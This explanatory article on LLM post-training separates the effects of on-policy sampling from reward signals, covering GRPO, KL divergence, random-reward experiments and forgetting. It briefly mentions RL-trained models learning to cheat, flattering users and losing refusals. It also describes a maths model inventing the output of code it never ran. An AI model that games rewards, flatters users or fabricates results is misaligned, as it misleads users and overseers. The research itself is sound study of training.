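# Separating the effects of on-policy sampling from the effects of reward signals

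## Two parts of reinforcement learning: who writes the answers and what scores them

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns that general predictor into a model that follows instructions, solves problems and declines certain requests.

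Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) are the main methods of post-training. In SFT, developers train the model to reproduce answers written by people or another model. In RL, the model writes its own answers to a set of prompts, each answer receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward can come from a person, a learned model of people's preferences, or an automatic check, such as comparing the answer with a known solution to a maths problem or running a unit test on code. Researchers call a reward from an automatic check a verifiable reward, and call training on it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

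Moving from SFT to RL therefore changes two things. The model trains on its own text, and a score determines which text counts. Researchers have found that models that went through RL differ from models that went through SFT in how many old skills they keep, how far a new skill generalizes, whether they still refuse harmful requests, how readily they flatter users, and whether they learn to cheat. A developer who wants the good effects without the bad ones needs to know which change caused each effect. If models keep old skills because they train on their own text, a method with no reward at all might keep them just as well. If flattery comes from a reward that favours it, changing who writes the answers may do little to reduce it.

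### On-policy and off-policy data

RL researchers call the model a policy and write it π(y|x), the probability of answer y given prompt x. Training is on-policy when the answers come from the current policy, and off-policy when they come from anywhere else. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) organizes its survey of the field around this distinction. Its off-policy category includes human demonstrations, a stronger model's output, existing preference pairs and replayed answers from earlier versions of the same model. Text that the model wrote under a different prompt is also off-policy, because a different prompt gives a different distribution over answers.

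People often confuse the distinction between on-policy and off-policy training with the one between online and offline training, which depends on whether the dataset keeps growing or is fixed in advance. Training is online but off-policy if the developer collects fresh answers from a different model throughout.

In practice, being on-policy is a matter of degree. Lambert's post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual algorithms as derived for on-policy training but slightly off-policy in use. Engineers commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch of answers, and after the first step the model being trained differs slightly from the one that wrote the answers. Large systems also generate text and update weights on separate machines, so the copy generating text has slightly outdated weights. Even two copies with identical weights can assign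 slightly different probabilities to the same token if they run on different software.

### The two losses

A training loss is the quantity that the optimizer pushes down. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the losses of SFT and RL side by side. In slightly simplified notation, where E stands for an average:

SFT: loss = −E[ log π(y|x) ], with y from a fixed set of answers

Policy gradient: loss = −E[ A(x,y) · log π(y|x) ], with y from π itself

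Developers mostly use policy gradient algorithms when they apply RL to language models. The factor A(x,y) is the advantage, which measures how much better an answer scored than is usual for that prompt. GRPO, a common policy gradient algorithm, computes the advantage by sampling a group of answers to one prompt, subtracting the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two answers out of eight are correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 while wrong ones get 0. The mean reward is then 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

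The losses differ in where y comes from and in the weight A. In SFT every demonstrated answer has a weight of 1, so training can lower the probability of bad answers only indirectly, by raising the probability of the demonstrated ones. In RL the weight can also be negative, and then the update makes the answer less likely.

RL is very close to SFT when correct answers get a weight of 1 and wrong answers get a weight of 0. The RL loss then becomes the SFT loss on the model's own answers that passed the check. Developers call this filtered self-training, and Shenfeld and colleagues call their fully on-policy form of it 1–0 Reinforce. It differs from SFT on somebody else's correct answers only in who wrote the answers.

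*Part 3*, a chapter on policy optimization in OpenAI's Spinning Up tutorial, warns that the value of the policy-gradient loss does not measure performance. The loss's gradient points towards higher reward only at the current parameters and only on data that those parameters generated. Repeatedly minimizing the loss on one batch can drive it down without limit while the policy gets worse.

### Why a constant reward gives no direction

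Suppose that for some prompt a model answers correctly and tersely with probability 0.30, correctly and at length with probability 0.10, and wrongly with probability 0.60. Suppose also that every answer earns the same reward, whatever it contains. One might expect training to strengthen the habits the model already has, since it writes its commonest answers most often and every one of them earns a reward. On average this does not happen, and the reason takes one line:

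E[ ∇ log π(y|x) ] = Σ π(y|x) · ∇π(y|x) / π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇ 1 = 0

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters increases a quantity fastest, and the sum is over all possible answers. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

Suppose each of the three answers has one adjustable score, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. When the model writes the terse answer, which has probability 0.30, the gradient of that answer's log-probability pushes the terse score up by 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. When the model writes either of the other answers, the gradient of that answer's log-probability pushes the terse score down by 0.30. The average push on the terse score is therefore 0.30 × 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.30 = 0. A more common answer is pushed up more often, but by less each time.

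Now suppose the text comes from a teacher, here another model, that always gives long answers. Each example pushes the score of the long answer up by 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, and no example pushes it back down. Training on another author's text therefore moves the model in a particular direction even if nobody has scored the text. When the model trains on its own text, the average direction comes entirely from the reward, while sampling determines which answers can be rewarded and how much each one counts.

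Subtracting a constant from all the rewards for a prompt makes the weights of wrong answers negative. In on-policy training, this reduces the noise in the update but, by the identity, leaves its average unchanged. So for any one prompt, filtered self-training with fresh samples at every step pushes the model in the same average direction as RL with negative weights. This doesn't hold for off-policy data, where lowering the probability of wrong answers from another source does change the average update.

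A constant reward under GRPO produces no update, because every advantage is zero. Updates from a random reward cancel on average over many batches, but not within one. Real algorithms also add clipping (a cap on how far one batch can move a probability), which can stop the updates from cancelling. Some models have improved at maths under random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses two rival explanations, a bias from clipping and the reinforcement of test answers that the model had already memorized.

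### Paying for correctness in the three-answer case

If the reward is now 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the ideal way to use it on the model's own samples is to discard the wrong answers and rescale the probabilities of the rest. The terse answer's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, and the long answer's from 0.10 to 0.25. By contrast, imitating the teacher that always answers at length gives the terse answer a probability of 0 and the long answer a probability of 1. Both models are right every time, so they would get the same score on an accuracy test.

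They have moved different distances from the starting model, π0. The standard measure is the KL divergence:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π0(y|x) )

For the reweighted model this is 0.75 · ln(0.75/0.30) + 0.25 · ln(0.25/0.10) = ln 2.5, or about 0.92. For the imitator it is ln(1/0.10) = ln 10, or about 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no fully correct policy lies closer than 0.92. Training on a teacher that happened to answer tersely three times out of four would also produce the reweighted model. Using a teacher's answers therefore doesn't by itself cause a large change, but it means the answers no longer depend on what the model already tends to write.

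KL divergence is not symmetric, and papers in this field use both directions. KL(π‖π0) averages over the trained model's answers, and KL(π0‖π) averages over the starting model's. In the three-answer case, KL(π0‖π) is infinite for both trained models because each gives zero probability to wrong answers that the starting model wrote 60% of the time. Real models never give an answer zero probability, so researchers can estimate KL(π0‖π). Shenfeld and colleagues use it as their main predictor of forgetting.

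KL divergence also appears inside many RL objectives, as a penalty with strength β for moving away from the starting model. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert derives the best policy under such a penalty by multiplying each starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescaling. With β = 0.5, the three answers end at about 0.62, 0.21 and 0.17. Both correct answers get the same factor, so the ratio between them stays three to one at any β, and their probabilities approach 0.75 and 0.25 as β shrinks. Several recent training recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped this penalty.

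Plain policy gradient does not carry out this ideal reweighting. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) points out that a correctness reward is the same however the model divides its probability among correct answers. Training still changes that division, because each answer contributes to the update in proportion to its current probability. The expected change in the log-ratio of two correct answers is proportional to the gap between their probabilities, and always in the direction of the more probable one. Lochab and colleagues confirmed this in a toy softmax model with three correct outputs, where the probability eventually concentrated on the output that had started with the most.

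The same calculation applies to the terse and long answers. With exact gradients, small steps and one free score per answer, the terse answer has about 92% of the probability on correct answers when accuracy reaches 95%, and about 96% when accuracy reaches 99%. Ideal reweighting would keep it at 75%. Shenfeld and colleagues' result that policy gradient finds the closest solution assumes that each round of training fits the reweighted distribution almost exactly, which a single gradient step does not do.

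Finite samples add to the drift because an answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight, and nothing reinforces it in the other groups. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that a correct answer is more likely to gain probability if it had a higher probability in the base model.

The comparison with the teacher still holds in this case, because even a complete collapse onto the terse answer would put the model at ln(1/0.30), about 1.20, which is well below 2.30. But "RL finds the nearest solution" would then be only roughly true.

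The drift can do more damage when correct answers earn different rewards. Suppose the long answer earns 1 and the terse one 0.9. The long answer is now the best, but the first update raises the terse answer's score about two and a half times as much as the long answer's, because the model writes the terse answer three times as often. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a more severe case, with a single prompt and a starting model that gives the best answer at least one time in six. The paper proves that REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, drives the probability of that answer close to zero while the average reward keeps rising, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover. This happens even with exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause, and a KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent it.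 As a remedy, the paper analyses moving the penalty's reference point to the most recent policy at regular intervals.

### The effect of sampling depends on the reward

The effect of on-policy sampling on answer length depends on the reward. Under the original reward, 25% of answers are long when the model writes them and 100% are long when the teacher does, so on-policy sampling cuts the share of long answers by 75 percentage points. If the reward instead goes only to answers that are both correct and long, reweighting keeps only the 10% of the model's samples that qualify. The teacher's answers were already all long, so the share is now 100% in both cases and the difference disappears.

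| Source of the answers | Long answers after training, if any correct answer earns the reward | Long answers after training, if only long correct answers earn it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own samples | 25% | 100% |
| A teacher that always answers at length | 100% | 100% |

The effect of the source is 75 points under one reward and zero under the other. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it means that no division of the outcome into a sampling share and a reward share holds in general. Moving from the cell with 25% to the opposite corner changes both the source and the reward, and whichever changes first gets credit for all 75 points. The effect of sampling can therefore be stated only for a particular reward, and the effect of the reward only for a particular source of answers.

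The distance from the starting model behaves the same way. Under the reward for long answers, the model that trains on its own samples ends at a distance of ln 10, the same as the imitator. On-policy training keeps the model close to where it started when answers it already gives fairly often can satisfy the reward.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from the AIME mathematics competition. Before RL, the unmodified copy solved the problem 4% of the time, and a copy that had first had SFT on the correct answer solved it 27% of the time. With a reward only for the right final answer, RL brought the SFT copy to 86% and the unmodified copy to 10%. With partial credit for intermediate steps, the SFT copy reached 87% and the unmodified copy 92%. The difference in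 what the copies were likely to sample at the start therefore led to a 76-point gap under the first reward, but under the second the SFT copy finished 5 points lower.

This result comes from one problem, with 128 samples per measurement. The partial credit came from a judge model that checked for five known steps of the solution, and developers can rarely arrange such a judge. Richer feedback also was not enough for a copy of the model that Clay and colleagues had trained away from the correct answer. It stayed at 0% under both rewards, although its partial-credit score rose, so it was relearning some of the steps.

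### Experiments that change one ingredient

To separate the effects of the two parts, researchers replace one and try to leave the other unchanged. They can choose from several experimental arms.

| Arm | Who writes the answers | What weights them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary on-policy RL | The current model | An informative reward, with negative weights |
| Constant or random reward | The current model | Nothing that depends on quality |
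| Filtered self-training | The current model, or a recent version of it | A pass or fail check, with failures discarded |
| Replayed samples | An earlier version of the model | The same reward as in ordinary RL |
| Offline preference pairs | Other models, people or an earlier version | A label for the better answer of each pair |
| Teacher in place of the reward | The current model | The teacher's probability for each token |

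None of these swaps changes only one thing. Filtered self-training is meant to remove only the negative weights, but if a developer samples once and then trains for several passes, the data also goes stale. Replay changes the age of the samples, but many algorithms also multiply each old sample by an importance weight, the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it. A perfect correction would make the average update equal the on-policy one, so what a replay experiment tests depends on whether it uses these weights and how tightly it caps them.

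Training on preference pairs usually changes the loss as well as the data. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known method for such pairs, raises the probability of the better answer relative to that of the worse one, without computing a reward for a fresh sample. A difference between a DPO model and an RL model could therefore come from the loss, the samples, or both. On-policy distillation, the arm that replaces the reward with a teacher, keeps the student's own samples but provides a signal on every token instead of one score per answer.

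Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods in a two-by-two design to test whether the source of the answers or the presence of negative examples matters more for forgetting. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce are on-policy, while SimPO (a relative of DPO) and SFT are off-policy. Of the four, only GRPO and SimPO use negative examples. The SimPO arm is the weak point of the design because it also uses its own loss. They chose SimPO because the simpler method of pushing down the log-probability of wrong answers was unstable.

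### What the arms have to share

Switching between experimental arms tends to change other settings too, especially the learning rate. A higher rate moves a model further on any data, and the best rate for SFT is rarely the best for RL, so comparing one SFT run with one RL run mostly compares their settings. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models per method, with SFT rates from 0.00001 to 0.00009 and RL rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved.

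That procedure also accounts for how much each model improved on the new task. A model that has learned little has usually changed little, and it will look well preserved for that reason alone. A fair comparison therefore uses models that have become equally good at the new task.

Filtering is easier to overlook. For the maths task in the same study, the SFT answers came from DeepSeek R1, which got up to 16 attempts at each question. The researchers kept one attempt with a correct final answer for each question where they found one, which was 96% of them. The SFT arm therefore already contained the information in the reward, because R1's answers had been filtered for correctness. This is good design if the question is about who writes the answers, because keeping wrong answers would have made the two arms differ in correctness as well as in source.

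The density of the signal also differs. A reward gives one number for an answer that may run to thousands of tokens, while SFT supplies a target for every token. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, a blog post, stresses that SFT makes stylistic filler more likely, just as it does the steps that matter for the task. Density can matter a great deal when the samples come from the same starting model. In Clay and colleagues' AIME experiment, partial credit took the unmodified copy from 10% to 92%. An RL arm with a sparse reward and a distillation arm with a signal on each token therefore differ in signal density as well as in the presence of a teacher.

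Distance from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, is the hardest of these to handle. One arm may forget more than another simply because it has moved further, which is a reason to compare models at equal distance. But on-policy sampling may protect old skills by keeping the model close to its starting point. If so, an experimenter who matches the arms on distance removes the effect under study and wrongly concludes that sampling does nothing. Comparing the arms at equal task gain measures the total effect of sampling, while comparing them at equal distance measures only its effect beyond keeping the model close.

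## Training on a model's own answers with a random or constant reward

When the reward is random, the model still trains on its own answers, but the reward carries no information about them. Any consistent change in the model must therefore come from the samples, the prompts or the algorithm.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *Spurious Rewards*, and their model got much better at maths. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model that Alibaba specialized for mathematics, for 300 steps on maths problems. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the researchers varied the rule that scored them. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

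| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | its final answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the model's commonest answer before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts some final answer in a box | 13.8 |

Only the random reward carries no information, since the format reward trains the model to use a format and the incorrect reward goes only to answers that the checker can extract. Shao and colleagues also suspect that many of the wrong labels are close to the right ones. The incorrect-reward experiment uses different prompts as well, because it keeps only the problems where the majority answer is wrong.

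GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so it pushes down correct answers that miss a reward just as hard as it pushes up those that receive one. The fact that most rewarded answers happened to be correct therefore doesn't explain the random result. The researchers also varied the probability of a reward. A probability of 0 changed nothing, as it must under GRPO, while probabilities of 0.001, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 all eventually brought gains of 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 answers contain a rewarded answer, and the other groups produce no update.

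Other model families mostly did not improve. Random rewards left the performance of Llama 3 models (from Meta) and OLMo 2 models (from the Allen Institute for AI) about the same or worse, and OLMo2-7B improved clearly only with the true reward.

### Clipping

The first explanation concerns the update rule. In this set-up the model wrote 1,024 answers at a time, and the optimizer then took eight steps on them, using 128 answers per step. From the second step on, the answers were slightly off-policy, so GRPO gives each token an importance weight R, its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Clipping limits how far training can push R away from 1. With the usual limit of 0.2, it works like this:

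- A token in an answer with a positive advantage stops contributing once R exceeds 1.2.
- A token in an answer with a negative advantage stops contributing once R falls below 0.8.

Under a random reward, advantages are unrelated to the answer and average zero, so their upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average while R stays between 0.8 and 1.2. If R has drifted above 1.2, clipping removes the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones, so the average push is down. If R has drifted below 0.8, clipping removes the downward pushes, so the average push is up. Clipping can therefore push a token's probability back towards what it was when the model wrote the token, even though the reward contains no information.

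Shao and colleagues conjecture that clipping favours tokens that were already likely. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit its upper limit, which is impossible, while a token at 0.02 hits its limit at 0.024. But this example leaves out the competing tokens. If there are only two tokens, with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, and the likely one rises past 0.88, the unlikely one drops below 0.12 and clipping pushes it back up. If the likely one falls below 0.82, the unlikely one passes 0.18 and clipping pushes it back down. Both thresholds are equally far from 0.85, so in this case clipping holds the probabilities in place and favours neither token. A drift towards likely tokens would have to come from something more complicated, and the argument needs experimental evidence.

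Shao and colleagues tested a random reward without clipping in two ways. In some runs they removed clipping from the loss, and in others they took a single optimizer step per batch, which keeps R at 1 so that clipping never acts. With clipping, the random reward raised accuracy by about 21 points, and the average probability of the sampled tokens rose too. Without clipping, accuracy did not improve on average. However, the runs with clipping removed were erratic, and a few of them reached high accuracy. The single-step runs took only an eighth as many steps, so they had less chance to change for any reason.

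*Exploration vs Exploitation* repeated the experiment with the same clipping limit, learning rate and group size, and got close to the opposite result. Runs with clipping could lose accuracy, and runs without it often improved. Clipping was active on at most 0.2% of tokens, and the paper calculates that the raw update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio doesn't rule out an effect from clipping, because it compares absolute sizes and the raw update has a random sign. Random updates accumulate with the square root of the number of steps, while a steady push grows in proportion to the number of steps. A steady push one seventeenth the size of the noise would therefore catch up after about 290 steps. The improvement in runs without clipping is stronger evidence against the clipping explanation than the ratio is.

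Clipping reliably changed entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different answers. Entropy fell in runs with clipping and rose in runs without it. Some runs of both kinds improved, so a more concentrated distribution cannot be the general cause of the gains.

The paper proposes that stronger models benefit more because their correct answers lose less advantage when random labels replace true ones. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, the expected loss is 4 units of advantage (before GRPO divides by the standard deviation), and if 14 are correct it is 1.75. In both cases, however, this is all the advantage the correct answers would have had under the true reward, so their expected advantage under random labels is zero. The proposal can explain why accuracy fluctuates less in stronger models, but not why it would rise rather than fall.

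### Memorized answers

MATH-500 is older than Qwen2.5-Math, so the model's pretraining data may have contained the benchmark's problems and solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, cites a study that tested for this by showing models the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B for only 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, the study found stable gains only from correct rewards.

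The results on the AIME competition support the same conclusion. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, random rewards raised scores on the 2024 problems by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for true rewards. On the 2025 problems, which postdate the models' training data, the rewards other than the true one changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each year has only 30 problems, so differences of a couple of points mean little.

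Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the model. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text high probability. During training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text, including the problem. Both rose in Llama and OLMo. The researchers traced the recall of answers mainly to layers 18 to 20, and they could strengthen or weaken the gain by scaling the activity of particular neurons there.

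This is good evidence that training can bring out stored answers, but it is less direct evidence about random rewards, because the perplexity measurements come from training with the incorrect reward, which, unlike a random reward, carries information. Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include questions the model had learned to solve.

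### Habits the model already had

Before any RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code. When asked for the distance between two points, for example, it wrote a short program, made up the program's output to 15 decimal places, and gave the correct answer, 3√13. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

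If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, that shift alone would have added about 10 points, or roughly half the gain. The habit does raise accuracy. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model open every answer with a sentence announcing that it would use Python, its accuracy rose by 15 points. When they gave the format reward only to answers without Python, it stopped helping. The incorrect reward still helped under the same restriction, so code cannot be the only habit involved, and avoiding repetition seems to be another.

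This also explains some of the differences between model families. Llama models wrote no code, so training had no such habit to amplify. A fine-tuned OLMo 2 model used code in 98% of its answers but did worse with code than without it.

The low starting score also matters here. Adding meaningless placeholder Latin to the prompt raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 68.8%, almost as far as random-reward training did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who criticize the baselines in several RL papers including this one, argue that a claim of improved reasoning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training. By February 2026, Shao and colleagues had revised their abstract to describe such gains as ones "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

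These explanations are compatible, because training can amplify a habit of writing code and a habit of recalling answers at the same time. But neither explains what causes this amplification, which is the subject of the clipping dispute.

### The prompts and the starting model

Clay and colleagues trained models with random rewards on either 100 maths problems or 10,000 varied chat prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when trained on the maths problems. On the chat prompts, it barely improved on one maths benchmark and got worse on another. OLMo 3 did badly on both sets. When trained on the chat prompts, a fine-tuned OLMo 3 collapsed in maths, general knowledge and instruction following at around step 400. Training on the maths problems mostly damaged its maths performance, with accuracy on the GSM8K benchmark falling from 86% to about 32%, while general knowledge fell only from about 65% to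 62%.

The narrow sets were less varied and a hundred times smaller, so the model also saw each prompt far more often, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from that of repetition. Clay and colleagues suggest that common answers receive more random rewards and are therefore reinforced. The zero-gradient identity rules this out on average, because common answers also receive more of the penalties. The fall from 86% also fits poorly with the idea that strong models benefit, although OLMo 3 may have been weaker on the training problems than on GSM8K.

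The best-controlled comparison is in *Probe with Participation Trophies* by Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026). They used two checkpoints of the same OLMo 2 model, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected and task-focused data. Each checkpoint generated a fixed set of answers to synthetic arithmetic problems. They then trained each checkpoint on each set, with identical random rewards, in 16 runs per combination.

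| Who wrote the answers | Mean gain of the earlier checkpoint (points) | Mean gain of the later checkpoint (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 |

Since the problems were synthetic, memorized benchmark answers cannot explain the gains. The starting model clearly matters. Whether that model wrote the answers itself seems to matter less, since the earlier checkpoint gained more from the later one's answers than from its own. These averages are fragile, though, because one run that finished at 80% accounts for about 4.2 of the 4.5 points in the top right cell. Mean changes ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points in ordinary random-reward RL at twelve mid-training checkpoints.

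Mao and colleagues also replaced the problems with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in some runs still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Some runs therefore strengthened a general way of responding to maths instructions without training on any real problems. However, the best runs are a poor summary of the results, because choosing a run by its test accuracy reintroduces the information that the random reward was meant to exclude.

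Noise alone can shift average accuracy, because equal increases and decreases in the log-odds of a correct answer can change accuracy by different amounts. Suppose random updates multiply a model's odds of being right by eight in half of all runs and divide them by eight in the other half. A model that starts at 13.5% accuracy ends at about 56% or 2%, so the average rises to 29%. A model that starts at 86% ends at 98% or 43%, so the average falls to 71%. This toy calculation matches the direction of the later OLMo 2 checkpoint's gain and of OLMo 3's loss. It predicts almost no average change for a model that starts near 50%, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did.

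### Fine-tuning on unfiltered samples

SFT on a model's own unfiltered answers amounts to training with a constant reward of 1 and no mean subtracted, so unlike GRPO with a constant reward, it does update the model. Thinking Machines' 2025 blog post *On-Policy Distillation* describes fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own answers to a broad set of chat prompts, with none filtered out. The model's score on IF-eval, an instruction-following benchmark, dropped at every practical learning rate. Lowering the learning rate over time could halt the decline but did not restore the original score.

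According to the post, every finite batch differs a little from the model's true distribution, so the first update changes the model. The remaining samples were drawn from the model before that update, which makes training on them off-policy.

The three-answer model from the previous section shows what happens next. It answers tersely with probability 0.30, and in SFT the average push on the terse score is the share of terse answers in the data minus the model's current probability of giving one. Suppose that 4 of the first 10 samples happen to be terse. The push is then 0.40 − 0.30 = +0.10, and the model moves to, say, 0.35. What follows depends on the data:

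- With fresh samples from the updated model, the average push is 0.35 − 0.35 = 0. Nothing corrects the accident, and further accidents add to it.
- With new samples from the original model, the average push is 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05, back towards the start.
- With repeated passes over the same ten samples, the push stays positive until the model answers tersely 40% of the time.

Stale samples are therefore not harmful in themselves, because a large enough set from the original model pulls the trained model back toward the original on average. The damage comes from noisy steps at a high learning rate or from fitting chance patterns in a small set. That would be consistent with the finding that a falling learning rate halted the decline. An experimental arm with fresh samples at every step would help separate the effects of staleness and noise.

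### Random reward as a control

On-policy sampling alone does not, on average, push a model in any particular direction, but in a real training run, finite batches, clipping and reused data can each move the model. Researchers who compare a trained model only with its starting point will attribute all of that movement to the reward. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B experiment, they would have attributed a 29.1-point gain to the true reward, even though a random reward produced a 21.4-point gain.

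Under the true reward, the model used more code at first and then less as it got better at reasoning in ordinary language. The two runs therefore improved in different ways, so the remaining 7.7 points can't simply be attributed to the reward either.

The same control applies to alignment. If a model's refusals of harmful requests drop by the same amount after RL with the actual reward and after RL with random rewards on the same prompts, the content of the reward did not cause the drop. The control needs the same clipping and number of steps, and enough seeds to report an average. For filtered self-training, the matching control is training on an equal number of unfiltered samples.

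## Loss of old skills under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A model that learns a new task often gets worse at tasks it could already do. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they measure it by running unrelated benchmarks before and after training. Several groups have found that RL causes much less forgetting than SFT, but they disagree about why.

### Four methods on the same questions

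In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT and RL to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and calls to software tools. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks of other abilities, such as common sense, general knowledge and coding. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 for correctness and no KL penalty. As accuracy on the new task rose, the benchmark scores hardly moved under RL but fell under SFT. They fell most steeply when the new task was maths, where even small gains came with large losses. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern when tested on opening and closing drawers.

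To find the cause, they ran their two-by-two comparison of training methods on the chemistry questions only.

| Who writes the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Other models | SFT: much forgetting | SimPO: much forgetting |

The results differ between rows but not between columns, which suggests that the source of the answers explains the difference. The evidence comes from only one task and one 3B model, and SimPO also uses its own loss function, which could also affect the results.

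All four methods use information about correctness, and 1–0 Reinforce still uses the reward as a filter, so the comparison does not test on-policy sampling without a reward. Without the filter, the method would teach no new task, so it could not be compared with the others at an equal gain on that task. In the random-reward experiments, OLMo 3 also trained on its own answers, yet it lost much of its maths ability.

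### Distance from the starting model

Training language models hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy version of the problem, ParityMNIST. A small network receives an image of a handwritten digit and must output a digit of the same parity. For an image of a 6, any even digit counts as correct, much as a question can be answered correctly in many ways. They first trained the network on this task together with FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. Then they fine-tuned it on parity alone and measured its accuracy on the clothing images.

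RL rewarded any label of the right parity. One SFT arm labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labeled even digits 0 or 4 at random, and odd digits 1 or 5. The arms had different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but all the methods fell on one curve when forgetting was plotted against KL(π0‖π), measured on the parity task. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96, meaning that it accounted for 96% of the variation. The R² was 0.93 for KL in the other direction and only 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, KL(π0‖π) gave an R² of 0.71.

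Two further tests suggest that the final distribution matters more than the training method. The researchers calculated the distribution of correct labels closest to the network's starting distribution and did SFT on labels drawn from it. This "oracle" SFT caused less forgetting than RL. They also did SFT on labels produced by an RL-trained network, which gave the same trade-off as RL between learning the new task and forgetting old skills. In the toy task, off-policy data caused no extra forgetting when it was close enough to the network's starting distribution.

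### What the theorem proves

Lemma 5.1 of the paper covers one round of filtering. Take a distribution p over a finite set of answers, and a reward R that is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Sampling from p and keeping only the correct answers gives

q = argmin KL(q′‖p), over all q′ with E[R(y)] = 1 for y drawn from q′

In words, no distribution that is always correct lies closer to p than q does. The proof is short. Let S be the set of correct answers, and let p(·|S) be p restricted to S and rescaled. For any q′ that gives only correct answers,

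KL(q′‖p) = KL(q′‖p(·|S)) − log p(S)

The last term doesn't depend on q′, and the first is zero only when q′ equals p(·|S). In the three-answer example, p(S) was 0.40, which gives the minimum distance of 0.92 found there.

Theorem 5.2 extends this to training. Let Π be the set of distributions the model can represent and P* the set of distributions that are always correct. Then policy gradient converges to

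π† = argmin KL(π‖π0), over all π in both P* and Π

The proof treats training as alternating between filtering the current model's answers and fitting the model to those that remain. It assumes a finite set of answers, a reward of 1 or 0, and an exponential family of models (one where each answer's score is linear in the parameters) that gives every answer some probability. It also assumes that the family contains an always-correct policy, and that either every fit is exact or the errors across all fits have a finite sum.

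Two of these assumptions conflict if taken literally. A model that gives every answer some probability can't always be correct, so π† has to be a limit that training approaches. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are not in general exponential families, and that training may therefore miss the closest solution.

The theorem is also weaker evidence for fresh sampling than it seems. If the model can represent any distribution, one round of filtering and one exact fit already reach the closest always-correct policy, and later rounds change nothing. Similarly, by Lemma 5.1, the oracle's labels in ParityMNIST follow the starting network's own distribution with the wrong labels removed. So the method that kept old skills best was in effect filtered self-training on data from the starting network, with no fresh samples. The same method did much worse in language models.

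### Removing the penalty and the advantage

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one new task: IFEval (instruction following), MMLU (general-knowledge multiple choice) or Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target). They measured forgetting as the average change across the other tasks, a maths benchmark and two safety benchmarks. Llama-3.3-70B generated the SFT answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones.

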